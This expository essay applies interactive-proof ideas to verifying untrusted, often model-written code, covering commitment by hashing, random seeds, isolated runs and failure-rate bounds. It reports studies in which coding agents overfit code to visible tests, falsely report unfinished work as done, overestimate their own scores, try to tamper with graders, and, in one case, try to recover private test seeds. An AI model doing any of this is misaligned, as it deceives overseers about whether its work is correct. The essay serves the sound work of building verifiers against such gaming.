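# Checking untrusted code with test inputs the checker chooses

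## Submitted tests, random challenges and what soundness means

Testing software means running a program on some inputs and comparing the outputs with the correct ones. In most projects, the people who write the program also choose the inputs. Language models now often do both, although the recipient has little reason to trust them. Complexity theory, which studies how much work problems take, offers an alternative called interactive proofs, which two groups of researchers described independently in 1985. In an interactive proof, a weak but honest party asks random questions of a powerful party it does not trust, and accepts a claim only if the answers pass its checks. For code, this suggests that whoever receives a program should choose the test inputs at random after the program is finished.

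The prover is the untrusted party, human or model, that supplies the program and claims it is correct. The verifier, or checker, decides whether to accept it. Here, the verifier can run the program but could not have written it, as is often true of people who ask a model for code.

### What twenty passing tests establish

*Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) describes a function that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote from a one-line request to parse a range of integers. The text "a-b" should expand to the list of integers from a to b, and a bare "n" should return the list [n]. The function strips stray spaces, splits the text at the first hyphen and raises a clear error if the range runs backwards. But it crashes with an obscure conversion error on "1-2-3", the empty string and "-3-5". A bare "-3" also crashes it, because the code splits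 at the minus sign and then tries to convert the empty text before it into a number.

Suppose this function arrives with 20 tests, on inputs like "4-7" and "12", and all 20 pass. The test suite is a certificate, meaning fixed evidence that the prover hands over. It establishes what the program returns on those 20 inputs and puts no constraint on the rest. Even if the endpoints only run from 0 to 999, there are 501,500 valid inputs, and the suite covers 0.004% of them. A lookup table that holds the 20 expected answers and returns an empty list for everything else would also pass. People often reasonably extrapolate from passing tests, but they do so by assuming that the writer attempted the general problem, which is in doubt when the prover is untrusted.

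A second weakness is that the tests can share the mistakes of whoever wrote the code, and more tests from the same source would not fix this. A writer who thinks of the hyphen only as a separator will write code that mishandles "-3" and will not think to test it. If the writer has misread the request, the expected outputs will contain the same misreading, so the tests will pass. The survey *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) describes a similar problem when a model generates tests mainly from the existing code, and the tests reproduce a defect instead of exposing it. It adds that filtering out tests that fail on the current code can remove the very tests that found a defect. A suite in which every test passes may have been filtered this way.

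*Coding Triangle* (2025) reports an experiment that helps separate the effect of badly chosen inputs from that of wrong expected outputs. Models solved programming problems, and their solutions were then run on tests the models had helped make. When a model generated random inputs and a reference solution supplied the outputs, measured accuracy exceeded accuracy on the real tests by up to 5%. When the model wrote both the inputs and the outputs, the excess reached 40%, and a model could get "Accepted" on a problem it had failed entirely. These figures are maxima over problems and models, so they don't cleanly separate the two effects. Still, the expected outputs look like the larger problem, and a verifier who draws fresh inputs but lets the prover supply the expected outputs probably gains little.

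A separate test writer does not necessarily help if both writers work from the same vague request. In Haeri and Ghelichi's experiments, the model that wrote the tests never saw the code. It caught 2 of 30 bugs when asked to plan its tests without the detailed specification, and 27 when given the specification as a plain paragraph. They chose small tasks whose one-line requests hide edge cases, so the gap is wider than one should generally expect. The specification made no difference on well-specified algorithmic problems.

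### How often code that passes its own tests is wrong

*Done, But Still Working* (2026) examines 893 runs in which Qwen3.6-27B, a language model with 27 billion parameters, worked as a coding agent (a model that edits and runs code by itself). For each run, it records the first passing test the agent ran and whether the agent's change to the code also passed hidden tests. In 5% of the runs, the agent had relied only on a script of its own, and 40% of those changes failed the hidden tests. That 5% is about 45 runs, so the true failure rate could easily be 30% or 50%. Better tests helped only somewhat. When the agent had run the module or file that the hidden tests belong to, 28% of the changes still failed.

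In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5, chains of 20 requests on real Python projects. The agents submitted their work when they believed it met the specification. They succeeded 95% of the time on average when each request was taken on its own. When each request built on the agent's own earlier work, success fell to between 66% and 84%, depending on the model, and the agents had reported the failures as done too. Cuadron and Gupta identify the agents' trust in their own tests as one cause, and found that those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake.

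In these two papers, between about 5% and about 40% of the code that its author considered tested was wrong. The share depends heavily on the model and the task, so none of these figures is a reliable estimate for a new program. The hidden tests are also finite and can miss errors, so if the tests are correct, the true shares can only be higher.

Mistakes of this kind also tend to persist when the same agent continues the work. In *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), ten agents extended a feature in stages and could run any check they liked. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) describes agents that stop early and report success after checking the work only against their own expectations.

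### Completeness, soundness error and repetition

Those percentages are all averages over particular models and tasks. Interactive proofs are designed to give a guarantee that holds for each false claim and each prover separately.

Completeness means that the verifier accepts a true claim, with probability at or near 1, when the prover is honest and able to answer. The soundness error is the largest probability with which any prover can get the verifier to accept a false claim. In symbols, a protocol has soundness error at most s if

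for every false claim x and every prover P*: Pr[the verifier accepts x after questioning P*] ≤ s.

The probability comes only from the verifier's own random draws, so it requires no assumption about how provers usually behave or how they came to make the claim.

A test suite is a protocol with one message and no randomness. If the expected outputs are right, the verifier can check the claim "the function is right on these 20 inputs" with soundness error 0 by rerunning the tests. For the claim "the function is right on every input", the soundness error is 1, because the verifier always accepts a lookup table that is right only on those 20 inputs.

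Other certificates do cover every input. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats certificates in general as single-round interactive proofs. Its examples include proofs for Dafny, a tool that mechanically checks whether a program meets a formal specification. The difficulty then lies in the specification, which somebody has to write correctly in the tool's language.

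A challenge is the alternative to a certificate: an input that the verifier draws at random after the prover has committed to its claim. One challenge may leave a large soundness error, and the remedy is repetition. Suppose a false claim survives one round with probability at most 1/2. The verifier runs k rounds with fresh, independent draws and rejects at the first failure. To win, the prover has to survive all of them, and the probability of that is at most

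1/2 × 1/2 × … × 1/2 = 2^-k.

If the chance of wrongly passing each round is 1/2, ten rounds bring the error below one in a thousand, and twenty below one in a million. If that chance is q instead, the error after T rounds is q^T.

The soundness error is easy to confuse with the probability that an accepted claim is false, which also depends on the proportion of submitted claims that are false. If 99 out of 100 claims are false and the verifier runs a single round with error 1/2, it accepts the one true claim and, at worst, around 50 of the false ones. More rounds fix this, but the number needed depends on the proportion of false claims.

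### Two graphs and a coin toss

The standard example uses graphs, which are sets of numbered points with lines joining some of the pairs. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. Someone who claims that two graphs are isomorphic can give the renumbering as a certificate, which is quick to check. For the opposite claim, that no renumbering works, nobody knows a general certificate that a verifier could check efficiently. Trying every renumbering is impractical, since even 20 points allow about 2.4 × 10^18 of them.

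Suppose the prover is a program whose supplier claims that two graphs, G0 and G1, are not isomorphic. For example, G0 could be a hexagon and G1 two separate triangles. Both have six points and six lines, and every point has two neighbours, so simple counting does not tell them apart. One round goes as follows.

1. The verifier tosses a coin in secret and so picks G0 or G1.
2. It renumbers the points of the chosen graph at random, with all 720 orders equally likely. Call the result H.
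3. It runs the program on H. The program has to return 0 or 1, according to which graph H came from.
4. The round counts as passed if the answer matches the coin.

If the claim is true, a good program always passes. Here it only needs to check whether H is in one piece or two.

Suppose the claim is false, and G1 is also a hexagon, with its points numbered in a different order. There are 60 distinct ways to number a hexagon, and after the random renumbering each comes up with probability 1/60, whichever graph the coin picked. H therefore carries no information about the coin. Even with unlimited computing time and a full description of the verifier's procedure, the program will be right with probability exactly 1/2. It passes all 24 rounds with probability 2^-24, about one in 17 million.

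The verifier tosses coins, shuffles numbers and compares single digits, without ever reading the program. This is enough for it to learn whether the graphs are isomorphic, which it could not have computed itself.

Shu and colleagues run this protocol with language-model agents as provers, using 24 independent challenges, as part of a benchmark of 100 tasks. The benchmark generates only true claims, so any failure is the prover's. On the 40 tasks with several rounds of interaction, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 24 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in 3. A verifier who rejects learns that the prover could not make its case within the rules, but not whether the claim about the graphs is false. With code, a wrong output on a valid input does disprove the claim of correctness.

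### Four conditions

The argument depends on four features of the set-up, and each has a counterpart when the claim is about code.

1. The claim is fixed before the challenge. If the supplier could replace G1 after seeing H, the calculation would collapse. With code, the prover has to hand over the final version of the program before the test inputs exist.
2. The challenge is unpredictable. A program that learned the result of the coin toss would pass every round with two identical hexagons. The lookup table is the same trick, played with test inputs known in advance.
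3. A known share of challenges exposes any false claim, whatever the prover does. For the graphs the share is one half.
4. The verifier can judge the answer. For the graphs it compares one digit with the coin.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, set similar requirements for a person who questions a language model about an argument. Their example is a conference schedule that supposedly has no conflicts. If the schedule has to satisfy J requirements and the organiser checks one of them at random, a schedule with a conflict fails with probability at least 1/J. This bound may be small, but it is known and holds however the model answers. Requests for clarification don't count as evidence in their protocol because they have no such bound on the chance of exposing an error.

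They also drop the assumption that the verifier makes no mistakes, which matters more as the number of rounds grows. A verifier who wrongly fails a correct answer 1% of the time will reject about 21% of true claims over 24 rounds. Repetition reduces the soundness error, but it also reduces completeness unless the judging is close to perfect.

Judging code requires an oracle, which decides whether an output is right or wrong. The oracle can be a reference program or a property that every valid output must have. Another language model might also serve as the oracle, and Cuadron and Gupta tested something close to this. Each of their ten models reviewed 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong. Seven of the models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations, while the other three rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. Judging a whole implementation is harder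 than judging one output for one input, so these results don't rule models out as oracles for single outputs, but they make any fixed bound on the models' errors hard to defend.

Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) state in *Trust but Verify* that the formal guarantees do not carry over to off-the-shelf language models acting as both prover and verifier. In their main experiment, on graduate-level science questions, 84.2% of the answers that the verifier accepted without revision were correct. On a harder set of questions, with weaker pairs of models, the difference in accuracy between accepted and rejected answers could disappear or reverse, a weakness that a prover could exploit.

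### Why ordinary code rarely meets the third condition

The verifier can arrange the first two conditions for almost any program and can often find some kind of oracle, but it generally can't know what share of challenges would expose a fault. In the graph example, half of all challenges expose a false claim that the two graphs are not isomorphic, because renumbered copies of isomorphic graphs can't be told apart. Code in general has no comparable guarantee, because a program can be wrong on only one input.

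Suppose a version of the range parser returns a wrong list for "417-902" and is correct on every other input. The claim "this function is correct on every input" is then false, but a challenge drawn uniformly from the 501,500 valid inputs exposes the fault with probability 1 in 501,500. Twenty challenges miss it 99.996% of the time. Half a million still miss it about 37% of the time, although the same number of tests without repeats would cover nearly every input. A function that takes two 64-bit integers has about 3.4 × 10^38 inputs, so the verifier can neither try them all nor draw enough random challenges to have a realistic chance of finding a single fault. If the prover can choose where to put the fault, random testing of the claim "correct on every input" therefore has a soundness error very close to 1.

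The actual parser from Haeri and Ghelichi's paper is in a way worse, because it handles every range with endpoints from 0 to 999 correctly. A verifier that draws inputs only from that set has zero probability of exposing the parser's fault, however many it draws.

There are two ways to get the missing condition back. One is to weaken the claim to "the failure rate is at most ε", where the failure rate is the probability that the program is wrong on an input the verifier draws from a stated distribution D. If this claim is false, each challenge exposes it with probability greater than ε, so repetition works again, with the number of draws depending on ε. But the verifier learns nothing about any single input, or about inputs that D leaves out. The other way is to keep the strong claim and look for functions, many of them algebraic, whose structure lets the verifier use random checks to gain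 confidence in the answer on every input.

### A correct program and an honest run

A similar-sounding but different claim is that an output really came from running a given program on a given input. This claim matters when the prover runs the code on its own machines and reports the result, as when a model reports that all 20 tests passed. A verifier with the resources to rerun the tests can check the claim that way. If the run took a thousand hours on rented hardware, the verifier needs a method that takes less computation, and interactive proofs exist for this purpose.

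One of them, GKR, is among the tasks in Shu and colleagues' benchmark and is named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, who published it in 2008. The computation has to take the form of a circuit made of layers of additions and multiplications. The prover states the final output. The verifier then works backwards, using random challenges to reduce a claim about the values in one layer to a claim about the layer beneath it, until it reaches a claim about the input, which it knows and can check directly. This works because the protocol treats the values in each layer as points on a polynomial of low degree. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so even one false value changes the polynomial almost everywhere, and a random point will nearly always reveal it. An error in ordinary code need not spread this way. In the benchmark's version, the polynomials use a number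 system with 2^61 − 1 elements, and the soundness error is below 2^-49.

Cryptographic proofs of execution replace this sort of conversation with a file that anyone can check later. The prover computes each challenge itself by applying a hash function (a scrambling function whose output it cannot control) to everything it has sent so far, so no live verifier is needed. Soundness then holds only against provers with limited computing power, and only as long as the hash function resists attack.

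A proof of execution shows that the program ran as claimed, but not that it meets its specification. A prover could give a valid proof that the range parser ends in a conversion error when given "-3", even though that behavior is wrong. Proving the execution of the whole test suite makes the verifier certain only that the program passed 20 tests whose inputs the prover chose.

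## Fixing the program before the inputs are drawn

A test for prime numbers, with arithmetic short enough to follow by hand, shows how much it matters that the prover commits to its claim before the verifier draws the challenge.

### Prime numbers and predictable tests

Suppose the prover claims that an odd number n is prime. For numbers with hundreds of digits, the verifier can't search for divisors. The strong test, or Miller–Rabin test, uses a second number a, the base, as its challenge. The verifier writes n − 1 as 2^s × d, with d odd, and divides each of

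a^d, a^(2d), a^(4d), …, a^(2^(s−1) × d)

by n. The number passes if the first remainder is 1 or if any of the remainders is n − 1. Every odd prime passes with every base from 1 to n − 1, so the verifier never rejects a true claim. A composite number, meaning one with smaller factors, fails with most bases but may pass with some.

One such number is 2047 = 23 × 89. Here n − 1 = 2 × 1023, so the base-2 test depends only on the remainder of 2^1023 when divided by 2047. Since 2^11 = 2048 leaves remainder 1, 2^1023 = (2^11)^93 does too. A verifier who always uses base 2 will therefore always accept 2047. Adding more fixed bases makes the prover search longer, but 3,215,031,751 = 151 × 751 × 28,351 passes with bases 2, 3, 5 and 7.

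If the verifier draws the base at random, any odd composite passes with probability at most 25%, a bound that *Four primality testing algorithms* (2008) states and uses. For 2047, 242 of the 2,046 possible bases let it through, or about 12%. For the larger number the share is 24.8%, close to the limit. A test with four random bases accepts that number only 0.4% of the time, while a test with the fixed bases 2, 3, 5 and 7 takes about the same work and accepts it every time. The prover knew the fixed bases before choosing the number, so passing with them is no better evidence than a certificate it prepared in advance.

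Fixed bases are safe for a range of numbers if someone has proved that they catch every composite in it. *Bridging Number-Theoretic Primality Testing And Algorithmic Optimization* (2026) gives the first 12 primes as sufficient for 64-bit integers. Errors are also much rarer when nobody chose the number to deceive the test. *Average Case Error Estimates of the Strong Lucas Test* (2023) describes earlier work by Damgård, Landrock and Pomerance, which implies that a randomly chosen odd 500-bit number is almost certainly prime if it passes the test with even one random base. That estimate does not apply to a number the prover picked. Likewise, a fixed test suite may be good at finding an honest programmer's mistakes but useless against a prover who prepared for it.

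Repeating a primality test eventually stops helping. Sixty-four random bases bring the error bound down to 2^-128, but *Too good to be true* (2016) points out that a cosmic ray is much more likely than that to flip a bit in the machine code and make the test accept composites.

### From submission to verdict

When the prover submits a program instead of a number, there are more ways to break the required order, in which the submission is fixed before the inputs are drawn. The verifier can protect this order in five steps.

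1. Record a hash of the program. With a modern hash function, the output serves as a short fingerprint of the file, since nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. This fixes the claim before the challenge.
2. Draw the seed, the random number from which the generator (the code that produces the test inputs) derives all of them. The seed has to come from a source that the prover can't read or predict. This keeps the challenges unpredictable.
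3. Run each input in a fresh, isolated process. This keeps the claim fixed during the test as well, because the program can't adjust to earlier inputs.
4. Keep the expected answers out of the program's reach. Otherwise a matching output may be a copy, and the verifier can't judge whether the program computed it.
5. Return as little feedback as the purpose allows. This keeps the challenges unpredictable for the next version the prover submits.

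The check also requires that a known share of challenges expose a false claim, and none of these steps ensures that. A theorem establishes such a share for primality, but for most code the verifier has to settle for a bound on the failure rate.

The hash has to cover everything that affects the output, including libraries and settings. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) freezes an agent built by another coding agent, records its software environment, and checks before the final evaluation that neither has changed. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 26 long engineering tasks, carries over only the files that the agent declared as its submission, so packages the agent installed along the way are absent when the verifier runs the work offline.

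Cutting off the network matters because a program that calls its author's server can behave differently even if its hash stays the same. The author can change the server's behavior once the inputs arrive. If a submission needs an outside service, the verifier can control that service instead. In a chess task from OWE-Bench, agents train a language model through a service that itself stores the chosen version and seals it with file hashes. A separate verifier then tests that version on 1,000 private puzzles.

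A seed computed from the program's hash can be checked by anyone, but the prover can also compute it before submitting the program. If a faulty program passes a random test with probability one in a million, the prover can edit a comment, recompute the hash, and check whether the program passes on the resulting inputs. After a million such variants, the prover will more likely than not have one that passes. Cryptographic proofs can safely derive their challenges from a hash only because their error per attempt is so small that nobody can feasibly make enough attempts.

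Seeds also need to be long. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a prover who has seen a few generated inputs could try every seed until one reproduces them, and then generate the rest. Cole and colleagues caught an agent running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol trying to find private seeds this way, though it failed. If the checker draws a new seed after each submission, even a successful search comes too late to change the submitted program.

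### Programs that keep state between runs

Methods for checking a program by running it often treat it as a fixed function, which always returns the same output for the same input. *Program Result Checking against Adaptive Programs and in Cryptographic Settings* (Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, 1989) considers the harder case of an adaptive program, whose outputs may depend on earlier inputs.

Suppose a program f should multiply its input by 7 and return the remainder after division by 101. The verifier asks for f(20) and gets 0, although the right answer is 39. To check the answer, it draws a random r and compares f(20 + r) − f(r) with 0. With r = 50, a program that is right on these two inputs returns f(50) = 47 and f(70) = 86. The difference is 39 rather than 0, so the verifier detects the error.

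A fixed function that is right on most inputs will fail this check for most values of r, because r and 20 + r each look like a random number. But a program that has stored 20 and 50 can detect that 70 is their sum and return 47. The difference is then 0, which matches the original wrong answer, and the same method works for every r.

Against an adaptive program, a checker's guarantee has to hold for every way an answer could depend on the questions so far. Soundness in an interactive proof requires the same, since the prover receives each question before answering and remembers the earlier ones. Some checks can meet this requirement, but others, including the one above, can't. The practical alternative is to send each question to a fresh copy of the program and prevent the copies from communicating. The answer to 70 then can't depend on 20 having been asked, so the simpler analysis applies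 again.

The verifier must do more than start a new process, because information can survive in files, caches or the memory of a graphics processor. The checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes clearing all leftover data and state before each task. One of the paper's examples is a benchmark for graphics-processor code that left the correct answers in memory that submissions could read. A program could also use the system clock to behave well until a certain date, so it is safest for the verifier to set the clock too.

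If each test runs in a fresh process, a pass applies only to using the program in fresh processes. A program that answers correctly 10,000 times and then starts returning errors would pass any number of isolated one-input tests but fail on a server that runs for months. For software meant to keep state, like a database, it makes sense to test whole sequences of operations, each from a clean start. The verifier draws these sequences at random, and the result covers only sequences of the lengths it drew.

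Some programs make random choices of their own, as programs built around a language model usually do. The failure rate then averages over those choices as well as over the inputs, and one correct answer doesn't show that the program will get the same input right next time.

### Expected answers and feedback

The safest way to protect the expected answers is to let the program write its output and exit before the checking code loads or computes them on a separate system. OWE-Bench gives some evidence that separation works. Cole and colleagues reviewed 2,912 attempts by 14 models and found 38 in which the agent tried to raise its score without doing the intended work. No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score, because the verifier used its own clean copy of the checking code.

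Feedback is harder to handle, since developers need it to improve their programs. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents to rebuild a web table as a reusable library, and scored the results with 222 hidden tests that operated a demonstration page. In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests. These runs passed between 148 and 189 tests, and all the working parts the researchers audited were in the library, as requested. In another 12 runs, the agents could run the tests, but saw only each test's name and whether it passed. Eleven of these runs scored 221 or 222. But in seven of them, parts of the library were missing or unused, and the demonstration page contained the tested functions instead.

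The feedback clearly improved the behavior that the tests covered, but it also made the score a worse guide to whether the agent had delivered what the researchers asked for. There were only three runs per agent and condition, and five of the seven bad cases came from one agent, so the rate could be very different elsewhere. Still, the experiment shows that even test names and pass marks can lead a prover to focus on passing the tests.

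Withholding the expected answers doesn't prevent agents from overfitting a program to the inputs they work with. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a small study in which agents repeatedly improved a program against a score. The failure reports no longer printed the right answers, and the agents knew that a held-out set existed. In five of its runs, the error on held-out data was still 1.6 to 13 times the error on the data the agents had worked with.

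The usual compromise is to use separate tests for feedback and for the verdict. *RefineRL* (2026) describes programming contests as working this way. Contestants see a few public tests, and a solution counts as correct only if it passes all the private ones. If the prover can resubmit, the verdict alone is feedback, so the verifier has to use new inputs for each new version and count the attempts.

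### Visible tests against held-out tests

Several recent studies measure how often model-written code passes the tests the model had access to but fails held-out tests. The rates range from about 1% to well over a third, and much of the variation comes from how the held-out tests relate to the visible ones.

The lowest failure rates come from withheld tests drawn at random from the same pool as the visible ones. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave three coding agents 145 hard contest problems and withheld a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. Google's Gemini CLI passed all the visible tests on 92 problems and failed a withheld test on 1 of them. OpenAI's Codex did so on 2 of 114, and Anthropic's Claude Code on 6 of 70. These were 2025 models, and the problems were small. The withheld tests also missed three Claude Code solutions that passed every test without solving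 the general problem.

The gap is much larger when the held-out tests combine features that the visible ones test separately. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) has 30 tasks ranging from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. For a database, a visible test might join two tables or group some rows, and a held-out test would do both in one query. Claude Code passed nearly all the visible tests, but its pass rate on the held-out tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. Zhao and colleagues call this difference a "reward hacking gap", but deliberate exploits were rare. More often, each feature worked alone and failed in combination. Showing the agents some combined tests reduced the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database task but increased it by 25 points on a compiler.

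*AgentSWE* reports an even starker result for agents asked to build a new system: those that scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases averaged 9.9 on the held-out ones. Each task had only two visible cases, though, and Wang and colleagues designed the six held-out cases to cover requirements that the visible ones omitted. *SWE-Gate* (2026) similarly finds that 34% of the code changes that passed the functional tests (221 of 644) failed a second suite that checked additional constraints. Both results mostly measure how little the first set of tests covered, and are weaker evidence about whether the agents tailored their code to those tests.

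On the 21 OWE-Bench tasks where Cole and colleagues could score both provided and hidden cases, attempts scored 18 points higher out of 100 on the provided ones. The gap was about 11 points where both sets were drawn the same way, 21 where the provided cases came with their answers, and 24 where the hidden cases differed by design. On the eight software tasks, 134 of 896 attempts (15%) passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden workloads. The benchmark kept only tasks on which leading models did poorly, so these figures are probably higher than they would be for everyday work.

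Asking the prover to predict how well its work will perform doesn't solve the problem, because all 14 models overestimated their hidden scores, by 21 points on average.

Cole and colleagues warn that a gap alone does not prove overfitting, since the hidden cases may be harder or the scores noisy. On one task, designing concrete buildings, they compared the agents' gap with that of the best-known designs on the same two sets. The agents' gap was larger by 0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1, and about half of that excess was linked to building size, which counts for more in the hidden set. A verifier with a generator can avoid much of this ambiguity by drawing both sets from the same distribution with different seeds. The sets then differ only by chance, so a drop too large to be chance is good evidence that the prover fitted the program to the cases it saw.

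### Secret inputs and contestable verdicts

Keeping tests secret forever also makes their errors hard to challenge. Gabor and colleagues found that tests for nine of their original 154 problems rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules, and they excluded those nine from the figures above. A correct program could fail such a test, and the program's author could not object without seeing the input and the expected output.

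The test inputs only need to stay secret until the program is fixed. Once the verifier has recorded the hash and given its verdict, it can publish the seed, the generator and the details of the test environment. Anyone with the program can then regenerate the inputs and repeat the test. A rejection is easier to check, since one input with a wrong output is enough. If the program makes random choices, the verifier should also publish the recorded outputs, because a second run may differ.

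Once the old inputs are published, submitters can see them, so the next submission needs a new seed. This takes almost no work if a generator can produce as many inputs as the verifier wants. The interactive-proof benchmark by Shu and colleagues uses a new seed and a new problem instance for each evaluation. Replacing the tests takes a lot of work when people have to check them one by one, like the held-out cases in *AgentSWE*, where a language model drafted the task materials and the researchers verified and refined each draft. The verifier may then have to choose between keeping the tests secret so they stay usable and publishing them so people can contest the results.

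Publishing the seed also doesn't prove that the verifier drew it fairly. Suppose a program is wrong on 20% of inputs and the test has 20 inputs. The program passes with probability 0.8^20, about 1.2%, so a verifier who wants to approve it would need to try about 87 seeds on average and could then publish the one that worked. A hostile verifier could instead search for a seed that makes the program fail. Even if the program is wrong on only 1% of inputs, about one seed in five or six will do so.

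A public draw that neither side controls, such as a lottery result on a date announced in advance, would prevent this. Alternatively, both sides can contribute to the seed. The verifier publishes the hash of a long secret number, the prover sends its own number along with the program, and the verifier then reveals its secret and combines the two numbers into the seed. Neither side can steer the result, because each has to commit before seeing the other's number. The verifier also has to record a hash of the generator before the draw, or it could change the generator afterwards to get whatever inputs it wanted from a fair seed.

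## How many random inputs bound a failure rate

Once the program can no longer change and the seed is fair, the verifier must decide how many inputs to run. For most programs, random testing can only support the claim that the failure rate under the stated distribution D is at most some bound ε. The number of runs depends on ε and on how much risk of wrongly accepting the program the verifier will take.

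### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the oracle judges every output correctly, and the verifier accepts the program only if all n outputs are right. Let the program's true failure rate be p, with p greater than ε. The program handles each random input correctly with probability 1 − p, and the draws are independent, so

Pr[the program passes all n runs] = (1 − p)^n < (1 − ε)^n ≤ e^(−εn).

The last step holds because 1 − ε is never larger than e^(−ε). The verifier wants this probability to be at most δ, and solving e^(−εn) ≤ δ for n gives

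n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε.

The table shows the smallest whole number of runs that satisfies the formula.

| Bound ε on the failure rate | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 10^-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 47 | 139 |
| 0.01 | 300 | 461 | 1,382 |
| 0.001 | 2,996 | 4,606 | 13,816 |
| 0.000001 | 2,995,733 | 4,605,171 | 13,815,511 |

Reducing δ from one chance in 20 to one in a million takes less than five times as many runs, while making ε ten times smaller takes ten times as many. The number of runs needed does not depend on the length of the program or the number of possible inputs.

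Statisticians call the 5% case the rule of three. The natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3, so after n runs without a failure, the verifier can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. Twenty passes on random inputs give a weak bound of about 15%, but twenty passes on inputs the prover chose give no bound. The lookup table with answers for 20 of the range parser's 501,500 valid inputs would almost certainly fail on the first random draw. The formula assumes independent draws, so it doesn't apply directly to fuzzers, which choose new inputs based on how the code behaved on earlier ones.

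The same arithmetic works for a program that makes random choices, except that repeated runs on one input replace fresh inputs. *ProbTest* (Christensen, Varshosaz and Pardo, 2025) describes a tool that calculates the number of runs this way. The tool repeats a test 390 times to catch a violation that occurs in 1% of runs, with a 2% chance of missing it. The formula above gives 392 because it uses e^(−εn), which slightly overstates (1 − ε)^n.

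A rule that allows no failures also rejects many programs that meet the bound. With ε = 0.001 and 2,996 runs, a program whose failure rate is 0.0005 passes only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.0001 passes 74% of the time. The verifier can accept such programs more often by allowing one failure and raising the number of runs to about 4,750. This keeps δ at 5%, and the program with a rate of 0.0001 then passes 92% of the time.

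The verifier has to choose its acceptance rule before it starts testing. If it instead restarts the count after every failure and accepts after 2,996 passes in a row, it will always eventually accept a program that fails on one input in a thousand, after about 19,000 runs on average.

### What δ means once a program has passed

The risk δ limits the soundness error of this test, which is the largest chance that a program with a failure rate above ε passes. A soundness error is not the probability that an accepted claim is false. Christensen and colleagues conflate the two when they write that, if all the runs pass, the property holds with probability one minus the error, which would be 98% in their example.

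If every program a supplier sends has a failure rate of 0.0011, about 3.7% of them will pass 2,996 runs, and every program that passes will exceed the bound of 0.001. Accepting a program with a failure rate of 0.0005 is not an error, even though it fails on some inputs, because the claim is only that the rate is at most 0.001.

To get the probability that a particular program is bad, the verifier has to say what it believed before testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, prefer to do this openly, and they count hours of running time instead of inputs. An observer who starts from a particular kind of complete ignorance, and then sees t0 hours without a failure, should expect the program to survive another t hours with probability

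t0 / (t0 + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another 9,000 is one in ten. For this observer, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate happens to be 3/t0, so the misreading of δ gives the right number. But a verifier facing an untrusted prover has no particular reason to share this observer's initial belief.

A supplier's good record gives only limited grounds for trusting its next program before testing. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n independent attempts, someone who started out ignorant of the success rate should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After twenty good programs in a row, the chance that the next is bad is still about 4.5%. This calculation assumes that the next program comes from the same process as the others, an assumption an untrusted supplier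 can easily violate.

### Choosing among many candidates

Suppose a language model writes a thousand versions of a program, all with failure rates just above 0.001, and the verifier keeps one that passes. If the verifier tests each version on 2,996 random inputs, about 50 will pass by luck, so the verifier will almost certainly keep a program that exceeds the bound.

The remedy is to divide the permitted risk among the candidates. If each of M candidates has at most a δ/M chance of wrongly passing, the chance that any of them wrongly passes is at most M × δ/M = δ. The verifier can then keep whichever passing candidate it likes. Replacing δ with δ/M in the zero-failure bound gives

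n ≥ ln(M/δ) / ε.

For 1,000 candidates, with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 9,904 runs per candidate. A million candidates need 16,812 runs each, because the number of runs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The verifier can use the same inputs for all the candidates, since the argument adds up their chances of passing and doesn't require them to be independent. This helps if the expected outputs are hard to obtain. The candidates have to exist before the verifier draws the inputs.

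### Resubmission and revealed failures

Candidates may also arrive one after another, as when a prover keeps revising a rejected program. Suppose the verifier keeps one secret set of inputs for up to 1,000 submissions and replies only "rejected" until one of them passes. Every reply before the end is the same, so the prover could have decided what to send after each rejection, including any random choices, before the verifier drew the inputs. The 1,000 submissions therefore count as 1,000 fixed candidates, and 9,904 inputs are still enough.

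The guarantee fails if the verifier shows the prover a failing input with each rejection and then reuses the set. The prover can add each revealed input and its right answer to a lookup table. After at most 9,904 rejections, the table holds the entire set, so it passes even though it is wrong on 98% of the range parser's valid inputs.

Revealing inputs increases the number of candidate programs. A reply can now name any of 501,500 inputs, so the prover might send any of 501,500 programs second and any of 501,500² programs third. Each revealed input adds ln(501,500), about 13.1, to the logarithm of the number of candidates. With ε = 0.001, the verifier would need about 13,100 more inputs in the set for each one it planned to reveal.

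Drawing a new set for each submission usually takes less work. With 9,904 fresh inputs each time, the total risk over 1,000 submissions stays at 5%, and the verifier can show the prover every failure. The old failing inputs are still worth rerunning to check that the prover has fixed the failures, but passes on those inputs don't count towards the bound.

### Weighting programs by prior probability

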